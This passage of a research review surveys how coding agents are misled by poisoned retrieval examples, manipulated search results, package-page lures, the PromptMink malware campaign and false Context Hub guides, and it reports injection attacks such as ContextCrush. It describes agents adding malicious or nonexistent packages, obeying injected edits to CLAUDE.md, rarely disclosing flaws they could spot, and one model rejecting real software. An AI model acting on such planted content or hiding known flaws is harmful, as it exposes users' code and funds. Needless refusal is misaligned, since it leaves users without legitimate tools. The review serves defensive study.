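A model with CodeGuarder and a poisoned collection wrote secure code more often than one with a clean collection and no defence. Much of that is a general improvement, since CodeGuarder also raised the rate of secure code by about 12 points with a clean collection. When the attacker knew the requests, poisoning lowered the rate by about 7 points with CodeGuarder, compared with about 10 without it.

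Results varied widely by type of weakness. On one model, DeepSeek-V3, CodeGuarder prevented 89% of a broad class of memory errors but only 8% of path traversal flaws, averaged over the three conditions. Gadey and colleagues also found that path traversal persisted in two of their models. With the defence on, Code Llama still reproduced the flaw in eight of ten cases and DeepSeek-Coder in nine, while Qwen's count fell from seven to two.

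The clean results also rank the languages in nearly the opposite order from the earlier study. Here C++ had the highest average share of secure output, at 76%, and Java the lowest, at 43%. The two studies had overlapping teams and some of the same models. The choice of tasks and the method of detection probably affect the results more than the language does.

Studies also disagree about whether CodeGuarder makes code less likely to work. Lin and colleagues found slightly better scores with it on two standard programming tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that with four open-weight models, losses in working code largely offset CodeGuarder's security gains. The later evaluation is more informative on this point because it counts outputs that are both functional and secure, which is what a developer needs. As another baseline, it reports that 29.2%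 of the working samples failed the security test when the models wrote code without retrieved material.

### How often would a bad example come up?

In Gadey and colleagues' main experiment, all 85 planted examples reached the model, so the first factor was 1 and the success rates of 0.80 to 0.93 measure only the second factor. Perfect retrieval is unsurprising when each request describes the task that a planted example performs. When the researchers reworded all the requests, the 85 examples were still retrieved, and the attack succeeded 78 times on Code Llama. The attack therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but the reworded requests kept the original tasks, so the results don't cover what happens when developers ask for something else.

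If only one request in ten retrieved a bad example, the success rate would fall to between 0.1 × 0.80 and 0.1 × 0.93, or about 8% to 9%. Some of Code Llama's outputs would have been vulnerable anyway. If the other nine requests in ten produced vulnerable code at its clean rate of 29%, the total share of vulnerable outputs would rise from 29% to about 36%. That is much lower than 93%, but still a serious problem for a company that generates thousands of functions.

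Gadey and colleagues tested a similar case using 50 tasks from a separate benchmark, which involved the same weakness classes as the planted examples but didn't correspond to them. A planted example ranked in the top three results for 8 of the 50 tasks, and 6 of those 8 outputs were vulnerable. The retrieval rate was therefore 0.16 and the rate of vulnerable output after retrieval was 0.75, for an overall success rate of 0.12. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only eight retrievals, but it suggests that a model may copy a bad example even if it was made for another task.

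Neither 0.12 nor 0.93 is a good forecast for a real system. A larger collection would contain more competing examples, which should lower the first factor. An attacker could raise it by choosing tasks that developers request often. The poisoned share of the collection is a poor guide to either effect, because the model sees only the few top-ranked entries. Estimating the real risk would require a record of what developers ask and what their systems retrieve, which none of these studies had.

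### Whether the results apply to current agents

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Code Llama dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 2024. Qwen 3.5 is from 2026, but Gadey and colleagues used a small version with 9 billion parameters and switched off its reasoning mode. That version reproduced the planted weaknesses as often as DeepSeek-Coder, but it responded best to the defence.

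None of the poisoning studies tested a full coding agent. Each model received a fixed prompt and wrote one answer. An agent can open more files, compare several sources, run the program and revise its work, any of which might expose a flaw. It also looks things up many times during a task, which gives a bad example more chances to appear.

Tests of complete agents show that current models copy insecure code too. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied five recent models in Claude Code or Codex. They changed how secure the existing code was in the project where the agent was working. They didn't plant examples in a retrieval collection, and they explicitly left deliberate poisoning out of their study, but they expect poisoned retrieved examples to work through the same mechanism.

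The researchers' more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects with known memory flaws. They removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version of each task and mostly insecure in the other. They checked the result by running the program on an input known to trigger the original flaw, which is firmer evidence than a language model's opinion.

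Every agent produced a smaller share of secure solutions when the surrounding code was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, with a range of 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. These tasks have no neutral baseline, because an agent can't complete part of a project without the rest of it, so some of the gap is probably the benefit of good examples rather than the harm of bad ones.

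A second experiment did include a neutral condition. Agents wrote 96 small web applications, either alone or beside finished applications that they didn't need to consult. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of working, secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Neighbours with weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application had no consistent effect. The agents seem to have picked up specific patterns that suited the task rather than becoming careless in general, which fits the retrieval experiments' finding on similarity.

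In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between results beside secure code and results beside insecure code to 39–55 percentage points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% beside secure code but only 68% beside insecure code. In the web applications, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of good examples, so it seems to have made agents rely less on existing code of any quality.

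These results suggest that copying isn't limited to old or small models. But the 35-point gap doesn't measure how often poisoning would succeed, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks that had similar code elsewhere in the project, and an agent has good reasons to stay consistent with its project. It might be more sceptical of a snippet from an outside collection, but none of these studies compared the two.

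The agents could often identify flaws in their own code when asked, but they rarely reported them unprompted. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions from three of the models and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When the researchers asked separately why the agents had written the code that way, 76.5% of the explanations cited similar, vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

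A separate review step might therefore catch many copied flaws, even if the same model reviews the code. Its false alarm rate is unclear because the researchers asked the question only of agents whose code was already vulnerable.

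## Search results and package pages written to be chosen by AI

A company can find and delete bad examples in its own code collection, but not on the open web or in a package registry, where anyone can publish and someone else decides the ranking. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sampled the search results for ordinary questions and found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results, or 4.3%, came from content farms and similar low-credibility sites. Most content farms just try to attract visitors, but publishers who want AI agents to choose a particular page or package have more specific methods.

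### How an agent arrives at a package

Suppose the developer of the download site also wants small previews of its images. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists the decisions the agent now has to make: whether to use an outside library at all, which one, which version, and whether something already in the project would do. If the agent adds a package, any other packages it requires, known as transitive dependencies, also become part of the project.

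When an agent looks for a library online, it writes a query and gets back a ranked list. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each result as an address, a title, a short excerpt and, when available, the text of the page. The model compares the results, perhaps searches again, and settles on an answer. A publisher can influence every stage without addressing the model directly.

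| Stage | What the choice depends on | What a publisher can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The words the agent uses for the task | Whether the page uses the same words |
| Ranking | The search engine's estimate of relevance and reputation | The page's text, the links to it, and how many related pages exist |
| Excerpt | The title and a sentence or two | Both, since the excerpt may come from a description the publisher supplies |
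| Reading | The text of the chosen pages | All of it, including claims about competitors |
| Package page | Name, description, README and version history | All of these |

This matters more when a model doesn't already favor one package. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) had two models complete a line of code that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose the same library in all 100 trials, and GPT-4o chose it in 98. An unknown package has little chance of being chosen in a case like that. But agents use a wider range of packages on real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different external packages in 7,888 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. When a task is more unusual, a model has less remembered knowledge to draw on and presumably gives more weight to the package page.

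### Ordinary optimisation and deception

Website owners have long tried to rank well in search results. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) notes that search engines recommend some methods, such as descriptive addresses, and prohibit others, such as stuffing a page with keywords. Generative engine optimisation, a newer practice, means rewriting a page so that AI systems are more likely to select and cite it.

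The rewriting alone doesn't show whether a publisher is acting in bad faith. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies pages that keep all their original facts but add statistics, citations and an authoritative tone. A fact-checker finds nothing wrong with such a page, and a filter that penalised these features would also remove good pages. The paper repeats an earlier observation that optimisation and manipulation work the same way but differ in intent.

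For a developer, though, the publisher's intent matters less than whether the claims are true. If a polished README describes a package that does what it promises, the worst outcome is that the agent passes over a slightly better one. But a README that leaves out that the package copies the user's passwords is deceptive, even if its tone is modest. A page can also mislead readers about who is speaking, as when the package's author writes three glowing reviews that readers take for separate opinions. Those reviews are deceptive even if every technical statement in them is correct.

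### Experiments with search systems

Nestaas and colleagues ran an early test on products in public use. They created web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for a recommendation. When an invented camera competed with real brands, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time. With a hidden instruction on its page, the figure rose to 59.4%, about the same as for the real cameras. The hidden instruction is prompt injection, but the team also tested chatbot plugins, add-ons that a model chooses by reading their descriptions, much as an agent chooses a package. Ordinary praise in the description made little difference, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals changed the model's choice without any instruction.

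The researchers' pages were too obscure to appear in normal searches, so most of the test questions specified which website Bing should search. Later studies avoid this problem by adding false pages to real search results before the model sees them. This makes the model's reaction easy to measure but assumes the pages have already reached the results.

Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to each set of search results and tested 17 models on 300 cases. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of runs when it had to work from a single search, 77.8% when it could search for itself, and 57.4% in a setup for longer research. In the research setup, pages containing prompt injections succeeded in 9.4% of runs, compared with 77.2% for pages containing misinformation, so the model was evidently better at resisting injected instructions than false claims. These rates are for difficult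 cases, because the researchers kept only those that had already misled a smaller model.

GPT-4.1-mini gave harmful answers less often when it was made to search more: in 74.3% of runs when it could make up to nine searches, and in 36.7% when it had to make all nine. But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned clean results. A publisher with dozens of pages might appear in later searches too.

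Chen and colleagues tested what happens when several false pages support each other. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service. The table shows how often the models recommended the promoted option, averaged across all 13.

| What the false results contained | Average success |
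|---|---|
| Hidden text giving the model orders | 0.3% |
| Hidden text presenting false evidence | 2.4% |
| A misleading excerpt above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One source that looked authoritative | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An authoritative-looking source and two others citing it | 37.2% |

The most successful methods contained no orders. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, increasing the number of apparently independent sources from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%. Showing the same source three times had no such effect, and moving the three sources from the top of the list to the bottom made no significant difference. Overall success rates ranged from 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

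A smaller test by the same team is closer to what coding agents do than those product questions, because the answer was an installation command. The researchers asked which skill, or add-on, to install in OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and supplied three false sources recommending a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the exact command. In a further test across three agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16.

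Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it also rejected real software. With clean search results, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was genuine. Rejecting everything unfamiliar protects a model from invented software but makes it little help to users looking for real tools.

GPT-5.4-mini jumped from 0.8% to 17 out of 18. Chen and colleagues noticed that it searched very little in the product tests, which suggests that it mostly relied on what it already knew. If so, its resistance would disappear whenever it had to judge something too new to know about, and programmers often need new packages. However, the sample is small, and the models only recommended the skills. Nobody tested whether an agent would install one and carry on working.

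### How little is known about live search

In all the results from 2025 and 2026 so far, researchers gave the page to the model themselves. Real search engines remove spam, and competing pages push each other down the results. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied public AI search engines. According to Li and colleagues' summary, these systems filtered out traditional search spam before it reached the model, but material aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked.

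AI tools sometimes do recommend deceptive pages. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025), a report from the security company Netcraft, describes how the AI search engine Perplexity listed a fake page first when asked for the Wells Fargo login page. In 2026, according to Futurism, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of a defunct British shoe brand's online shop. Both cases involve chatbots helping ordinary customers. None of this work measures how often coding agents doing live searches reach pages written to attract them.

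### ImportSnare and package recommendations

*ImportSnare* is about packages, but it uses a fixed retrieval collection instead of live search. Ye and colleagues added poisoned documents to collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code. They asked various models for programs that would normally use a popular library, and counted how often the code instead imported a package name the attacker had chosen. The attacker had seen a sample of typical requests but not the test requests.

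Each poisoned document contained an addition that raised its search ranking and a comment recommending the attacker's package. Ye and colleagues compare the comment to indirect prompt injection, but it reads as advice to a programmer, so it falls on the border between an order and a false claim.

The paper reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts, but this holds for only some models. For matplotlib, the attack succeeded in 67.7% of tests on GPT-4o-mini, 27.4% on DeepSeek-V3, 25.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.7% on GPT-4o and 3.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Without a small Llama model that was also used to build the attack, the main results cover 126 combinations of model and package name. Only 12 of these exceed 50%, nine of them in Rust. The highest JavaScript result is 16.3%.

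Even the high figures need context. In the matplotlib tests, about seven of the ten documents returned by the search were poisoned, although poisoned documents made up only 0.15% of the collection. That repetition is some reason for a model to accept the recommendation, yet GPT-4 Turbo almost never followed it. Some samples are also tiny. The results for seaborn, another charting library, are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies only about 15 test requests.

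The baseline tests may be more relevant to an ordinary package page, because they used one plain false recommendation and nothing to raise the document's rank. On GPT-4o-mini, the baseline succeeded in 0% to 29.4% of tests, depending on the Python package, compared with 11.5% to 67.7% for the full attack. The full attack's extra engineering helped a good deal for most of these packages.

Misspelled well-known names did poorly, apparently because the models corrected them. Names suggesting a safer or newer version of a library generally did better, and one that openly identified the package as malware succeeded in about half the tests on two models. An attacker can poison the documents before the package exists and register the name later, so these attacks overlap with the problem of package names that models invent on their own.

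The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment ended with the import line. In a demonstration, Ye and colleagues also misled the coding assistant Copilot with manipulated reference code, but they reported no success rates for coding agents. They had not seen such an attack outside the laboratory.

### The fraudulent Solana interface

In an earlier and simpler case, from November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT to help write a trading bot for Solana, a blockchain network. ChatGPT suggested code that used a web service which turned out to be run by a thief. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the code sent that service the private key of the trader's wallet. The trader had used their main wallet, a mistake they blamed on rushing and juggling too many tasks, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

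ChatGPT probably found the service through a live web search, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, because a screenshot of the conversation showed a list of sources. The founder of a blockchain security company had presented this as a case of poisoned training data, but the website's address was only two months old, which also makes that explanation unlikely. The site had little more than documentation and code, but that is what someone looking for a programming interface expects to find.

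Rashid also found tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories promoting the same interface as the website, some of them from fake GitHub accounts with profile pictures and plausible activity histories. This resembles the apparent agreement between sources that worked so well in the experiments. At least five people had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tool use.

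Rashid concludes that the thieves built the accounts to get into AI training data. That may be right, but the report includes no evidence of their intent, and tutorials and tidy profiles would attract human programmers too. The original victim was using a chatbot and ran the code personally. A coding agent with access to the wallet could have run the code without a person's help.

### PromptMink

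In the PromptMink campaign, a coding assistant helped add a harmful package. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report from the software security company ReversingLabs, describes more than 300 versions of 60 packages, published over seven months and mostly aimed at cryptocurrency developers.

The attackers used two layers of packages. A bait package offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Most of its many dependencies were popular and harmless, but one was a second package that stole passwords and keys. Installing the bait automatically installed this second package too. When the npm registry removed a malicious package, the attackers published a replacement and made it a dependency of the bait, so the bait could keep building a reputation.

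| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The first malicious package appears on npm, closely followed by a bait package that soon depends on it |
| 7 October 2025 | npm removes the malicious package, and the attackers publish the same code under another name that day |
| 20 November 2025 | The security company JFrog describes part of the campaign, and the attackers switch another bait package to a new dependency |
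| January 2026 | An AI agent mentions on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that it used the bait package |
| 23 February 2026 | A version of the malware appears on PyPI |
| 28 February 2026 | A change co-authored by Claude Opus adds the bait package to a cryptocurrency trading agent |
| March 2026 | New versions can copy whole projects, including their source code |
| 29 April 2026 | ReversingLabs publishes its report |

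ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Its evidence includes the choice of cryptocurrency targets, the hosting service, the organisation of the attackers' servers, and the months of work on a single package. The packages also overlap with those from earlier campaigns that researchers had tied to North Korea. Pezo says these clues "strongly suggest" the group, and evidence of this type can't support a much stronger conclusion.

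The February change matters most for understanding how agents choose. The project was a trading agent, apparently developed for a programming competition. Its public history shows that Claude Opus co-authored the change, which added the bait package and, through it, the malicious one. Pezo writes that this gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but doesn't describe a particular theft.

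The reason for the choice is much less certain. The READMEs contained boasts about how well the packages did their jobs. Pezo infers from these boasts and the number of packages that the real targets "might have been the AI coding agents". In places, the report makes the stronger claim that the packages fooled coding agents more successfully than humans. It supports this with the trading agent and the Moltbook post, but gives no count of human victims for comparison.

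A co-author line shows that Claude worked on the change, but not who picked the package. The developer could have asked for it by name, or Claude could have found it in a search and chosen it because few other packages offered the necessary function. The Moltbook agent gave a similar reason, saying the package had a function it needed. Persuasive documentation may have helped in both cases, but so far the evidence shows only that the documentation existed and that a person or an agent chose the package.

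The two-layer structure doesn't settle whether AI agents were the target either. The Hacker News describes another campaign, Contagious Trader, in which a harmless package also brought in a malicious one. It also describes a related North Korean operation that hid bad dependencies in coding tests for human job applicants. Hiding the harmful part one level down works on anyone who checks only the package they asked for.

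A log of the session would show what Claude searched for and read before it made the change. To test the wider claim, researchers could give an agent the same task many times, vary only the README, and count how often it picks the package. Pezo points out that attackers can test a lure on a coding agent this way before publishing it, which is much harder to do with a human victim.

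## Planted entries in shared documentation and skill collections

An agent that searches the web must choose among pages written by strangers. Documentation services are meant to spare it that choice by collecting reference material and putting it directly into the agent's context. Developers who install such a service often tell their agents to rely on it, so a false page in the collection starts with more credibility than the same page on the open web.

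These services meet a need, because models learn from old code and often call other companies' software in outdated ways. The AI researcher Andrew Ng announced one of them, Context Hub, in *Context for Coding Agents* (2026). It is a free collection of documentation for popular tools such as databases and payment processors. An agent uses one short command to search it and another to fetch a page. A week later, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), Ng wrote that the collection had since grown from under 100 documents to almost 1,000.

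Skill collections distribute larger bundles, which can contain scripts as well as guidance and code examples. The collections themselves can also be far bigger. Qu and colleagues note in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* that one marketplace, SkillsMP, listed more than 630,000 skills in March 2026 and required no security review.

### From contribution to use

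A page goes through five steps before it affects any code. The table shows these steps for Context Hub in March 2026. It draws on the project's README, which appears in *Context Hub*, an entry in ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, and on developer Mickey Shmueli's audit, *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026).

| Step | What happens | What it establishes about the content |
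|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Anyone can propose a document, and contributors themselves state whether it is official | Nothing |
| Review | A maintainer accepts the document | Whatever the maintainer checked |
| Publication | The project adds the document to the collection and puts it online | Nothing further |
| Fetching | Context Hub's software copies the text into the agent's context | Nothing further |
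| Use | The agent writes code from it | At most, that the code runs |

Shmueli found no automatic check of a page's content at any step, which leaves only the maintainer's review. To catch a false dependency, a maintainer would have to compare the page with the vendor's own documentation or look up every package it names. A small team would have struggled to do that by hand for the 130 or so new documents a day that Ng's figures imply.

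Context Hub also lets agents rate a page up or down, and Ng hoped they might someday update the documentation themselves. Ratings can expose a page whose code fails, but they are much less useful against a flaw like the missing path check, which doesn't stop the code from working.

Context7, a similar service from Upstash, adds information about publishers. When an agent looks for documentation, the service returns a list of matching libraries, ranked partly by a trust score, with signals meant to guide the model towards trustworthy sources. According to Context7, the trust score reflects the GitHub profile behind a library, including its stars, followers and account age. Libraries that score at least 9 automatically receive a "verified" label, as do the 100 most requested libraries.

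The automatic label is therefore based on a publisher's standing or a library's popularity, and doesn't show that anyone has read the documentation. Adding a public library to the collection is separate from claiming ownership of it, so a listing doesn't show that the owner added it. Researchers at the security company Noma warned that people can manipulate signals such as GitHub reputation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. The thieves behind the fraudulent Solana interface had already used fake GitHub accounts with plausible histories.

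In June, Stack Overflow (2026) opened a trial version of a service for agents that relies on people and later users to check agents' posts. An agent that solves a new problem drafts a post, and its skill file includes an instruction to show the draft to the person in charge before publishing. Agents and developers who later try the solution report whether it worked and what they had to change. Each agent belongs to a human account, and its posts can affect that account's reputation.

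This gives a reader more to go on than a maintainer's approval alone, but the reports mostly show that a solution works. Ten users could honestly confirm that the unsafe download function delivers files. If their agents all run the same model, they may miss the same flaws, so ten confirmations could be worth little more than one. Stack Overflow holds its reusable design patterns, which it calls Blueprints, to the highest standard because "one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent building that kind of thing."

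A careful review also protects users only if they receive the version that the reviewer saw. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents could install plugins (extensions) that differed from the reviewed version. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that marketplaces tied each plugin to a specific reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

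### The Context Hub audit

Shmueli wrote two false guides to test what agents do after fetching one. One covered Stripe, a widely used payment service, and the other covered Plaid, a less familiar service that connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide presented a nonexistent package as a normal requirement, in both the installation command and the sample code. Shmueli never uploaded the guides to the public collection. Context Hub's own software delivered them from a local disk, so the agent received them in the same form as real pages.

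The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, listed from least to most capable. Each model was tested at four effort levels, which control how much it reasons. It ran ten times with each of the two guides at every level, for a total of 240 runs across the three models. Each run began with a clean project folder, and a script then searched the resulting files for the false package's name.

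| Model | Package in project files | Configuration file changed | Warning to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

"Project files" here means the program itself and the list of packages it needs. A model would almost never choose this exact package name by chance, so these counts are meaningful without a clean baseline.

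Extra reasoning seems to have helped Sonnet, which added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Haiku added it in every run at every effort level and never told the developer that anything was odd.

A warning didn't always mean the project was clean. Shmueli reports that some runs produced both an explicit warning about the package and a package list that included it, but doesn't say how many. Such runs were probably uncommon, because in every set of ten runs with the Plaid guide, the number in which Sonnet warned about the package and the number in which it added the package total exactly ten, as they would if it nearly always did only one of the two.

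In some runs with the configuration file, Sonnet both gave a warning and made the change. The published counts of warnings and changes add up to 11 in four of its eight sets of ten runs, so at least four runs included both. A person who reads such a warning can undo the change, but if the agent is working unattended, the change stays.

Opus never added the package to the project files, but it warned the developer in only 9 of 40 runs with the Stripe guide, compared with 30 of 40 with the Plaid guide. Without a warning, the developer had no reason to report the page, so it would have stayed in the collection for the next agent. Shmueli suggests that Opus was more cautious with the Plaid guide because Plaid is less familiar, but acknowledges that the two guides also differed in structure.

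### What the audit leaves open

The configuration results are examples of prompt injection rather than poisoned advice, because both guides explicitly told the agent to add a rule about the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance for Claude Code. They still matter in practice, since teams usually share this file along with the code, so the false rule is shared too. Opus made all 15 of its changes in the Stripe runs.

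The prompts also made compliance more likely. The system prompt told the agent to look up documentation in Context Hub before writing any code and to follow the setup steps there, and the user's request named the page to fetch. Haiku's rate of 80 out of 80 might therefore be lower if a developer merely asked for a payment form. Opus's zero is more impressive because it left out the package despite those prompts.

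Two features of the guides could have made the models more suspicious than they would be in a real attack. The packages did not exist, so a model that looked one up would have found nothing. The request to change CLAUDE.md may also have looked odd in a payment tutorial. Shmueli did not test guides without that request, so the audit did not measure how well the false installation command and sample code work alone.

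Nobody tested whether the maintainers would reject a false guide. Shmueli observed that they accepted documentation within hours and that some core team members approved their own contributions. That suggests light review, though someone might still have noticed a false guide. The audit measured only what happens after a page is in the collection and an agent has fetched it.

Shmueli develops LAP, a competing tool that builds its pages from official specifications without community contributions, and discloses this in the audit. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the broader criticisms of Context Hub. It matters less for the counts, because they came from a simple text search and Shmueli published the records of the individual runs.

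One of those broader criticisms is doubtful. Shmueli reports that Context Hub had no SECURITY.md, the file where a project usually explains how to report a vulnerability, but the ecosyste.ms index entry lists one as of 20 March 2026, the day the audit began.

### How the services responded

Before the audit, Ng had written about the need for "strong safeguards for privacy and security" when agents share what they learn. When the audit ended on 23 March, several security proposals from Context Hub's users were still waiting for review, including one to verify the integrity of its content. Shmueli also found no public acknowledgement of a detailed vulnerability report filed on 12 March. Shmueli did not submit the new findings as a proposed change, because the team had not engaged with earlier ones. The audit does not cover anything the maintainers may have fixed since then.

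Automated scans in the following weeks raised a related concern about skills that teach agents to use Context Hub. In April, Snyk's *Security Audit* (2026) flagged one that tells the agent to write code strictly from the documentation it fetches. In May, Socket's *context-hub* (2026) flagged another for telling the agent to treat fetched content as authoritative, but found no clear evidence of malware. The scans examined the skills, not the documentation. The flagged instructions are close to the system prompt in Shmueli's audit, which makes that prompt look less artificial.

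Upstash's Context7 service let library owners attach custom instructions, which it delivered to agents together with the documentation. Noma's researchers showed that an attacker could use this feature to make an agent steal credentials and delete files. They reported the flaw, called ContextCrush, on 18 February 2026, and Upstash released a fix on 23 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A later advisory, VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected.

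ContextCrush was prompt injection, and a service can deal with it by filtering or removing the feature that carries the instructions. Neither measure would address a false code example in the documentation itself.

### Orders and examples compared

Shmueli's guides mixed false advice with an explicit request, so they cannot show which of the two works better on an agent. Qu and colleagues compared orders with poisoned examples by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,070 test cases of each kind.

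| Form of the attack | Agent ran the harmful code | Agent ran it or only wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit orders | 0% | Not reported |
| Poisoned examples | 2.3% | 13.5% |

The fair comparison is between 0% and 2.3% (25 of 1,070 cases). That share is small, but 25 cases are too many to attribute to chance. In another 119 cases, the agent wrote the harmful code without running it, and that code could still cause damage if a developer later used the file.

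The orders in this test were blunt, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated injection might narrow the gap.

The paper's summary gives a larger gap, with 0% for orders under strong defences and 11.6% to 33.5% for examples. These figures are not directly comparable. The range for examples covers eight combinations of harness and model, but Qu and colleagues report the test with explicit orders for only one of them. The range also includes code that the agent wrote but never ran.

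The 33.5% figure is for GLM-4.7 in OpenHands, a harness that relies on the model's own caution. The same model's figure was 16.8% in Claude Code, which has further protections. GLM-4.7 might also have followed some explicit orders in OpenHands, which would make the gap between orders and examples there smaller than 33.5 points.

Technical failures also distort the range. Errors such as timeouts ended 61.0% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex and 64.5% with MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands. The published rates count these runs as unsuccessful attacks. The Codex setup had the lowest published rate, 11.6%, but 124 of its 417 completed runs, about 30%, wrote or ran harmful code. Excluding the failed runs raises the MiniMax rate from 27.0% to 76%.

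Those adjusted rates are rough, because the runs that failed may have differed from the ones that finished. But the adjustment would considerably reorder the eight setups, so the published range is a poor basis for ranking models or harnesses.

All of these tests began with the harmful skill already in the agent's context. Qu and colleagues left to future work the question of how an agent or developer comes to pick such a skill from a marketplace. They note that an attack might be less likely to succeed in a real system with hundreds of skills.

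## Outdated documentation and package names nobody owns

Outdated documentation can mislead an agent even when nobody planted it. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give an example from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. In August 2019 its developers deprecated a function for solving a common type of equation, meaning they advised against using it and planned to remove it. In June 2021 they deprecated the replacement too. A tutorial updated in 2020 to use the replacement would have been out of date again within eighteen months.

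Errors like this mostly waste time, because the program stops with an error message when it calls the removed function. Other kinds of outdated advice are harder to notice.

| What changes | Example of old advice | Does it still seem to work? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers replace an interface | A call to a deprecated function | Yes, until they remove the function |
| A setting stops being safe | A number of password-hashing rounds chosen for slower computers | Yes |
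| Someone finds a flaw in one version | An installation command with that version number | Yes |
| A package name or web domain has no owner | An installation command for a package that has since been renamed | No, until somebody else registers the name |

The last case is peculiar because the advice fails at first and then starts working again. By then the name belongs to a stranger.

### The same mistake from memory and from the page

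An agent can draw on what its model learned in training and on what it looks up. These sources are not fully independent, because both draw on the same public code and tutorials. Suppose a model's training leads it to use the wrong interface for 10% of tasks, and 10% of the pages it finds are also wrong. If the errors were independent, both sources would be wrong in 1% of cases. If the model learned its errors from those same pages, both could be wrong in up to 10% of cases, and the agent would find that the two sources agree.

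Wang and colleagues studied the first source, memory, in seven models of the time, from small open ones to GPT-3.5. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each one off just before that call and asked the models to continue.

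All seven models produced deprecated calls. Wang and colleagues trace this to old calls in the training data and to the lack of any information about deprecation when the model writes its answer. Results also differed considerably depending on whether a function had originally used the old call or the new one, so the surrounding code mattered. An agent that maintains an old project is therefore even more likely to use the old interface, because of the project's existing code.

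When the researchers forcibly replaced the old call and let the model finish the line, they repaired more than 85% of cases in every open model. Adding a note that named the right function did not work well enough. Current models follow written corrections much better than those did, so the note would probably work better now. Old examples are a more lasting problem, because programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls, according to earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues.

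### Versions with known flaws

A package manager normally installs the newest version of a package unless someone specifies another. An agent that writes a version number from memory, or copies one from an old page, overrides this default. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that 75.0% of the new dependencies agents added came with a version constraint, and counts this as good practice. A constraint makes a project's behaviour more predictable, but it can also keep the project on a release with a published flaw.

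In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla and colleagues at Purdue University measured how often that happens across 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was public before the change was proposed.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
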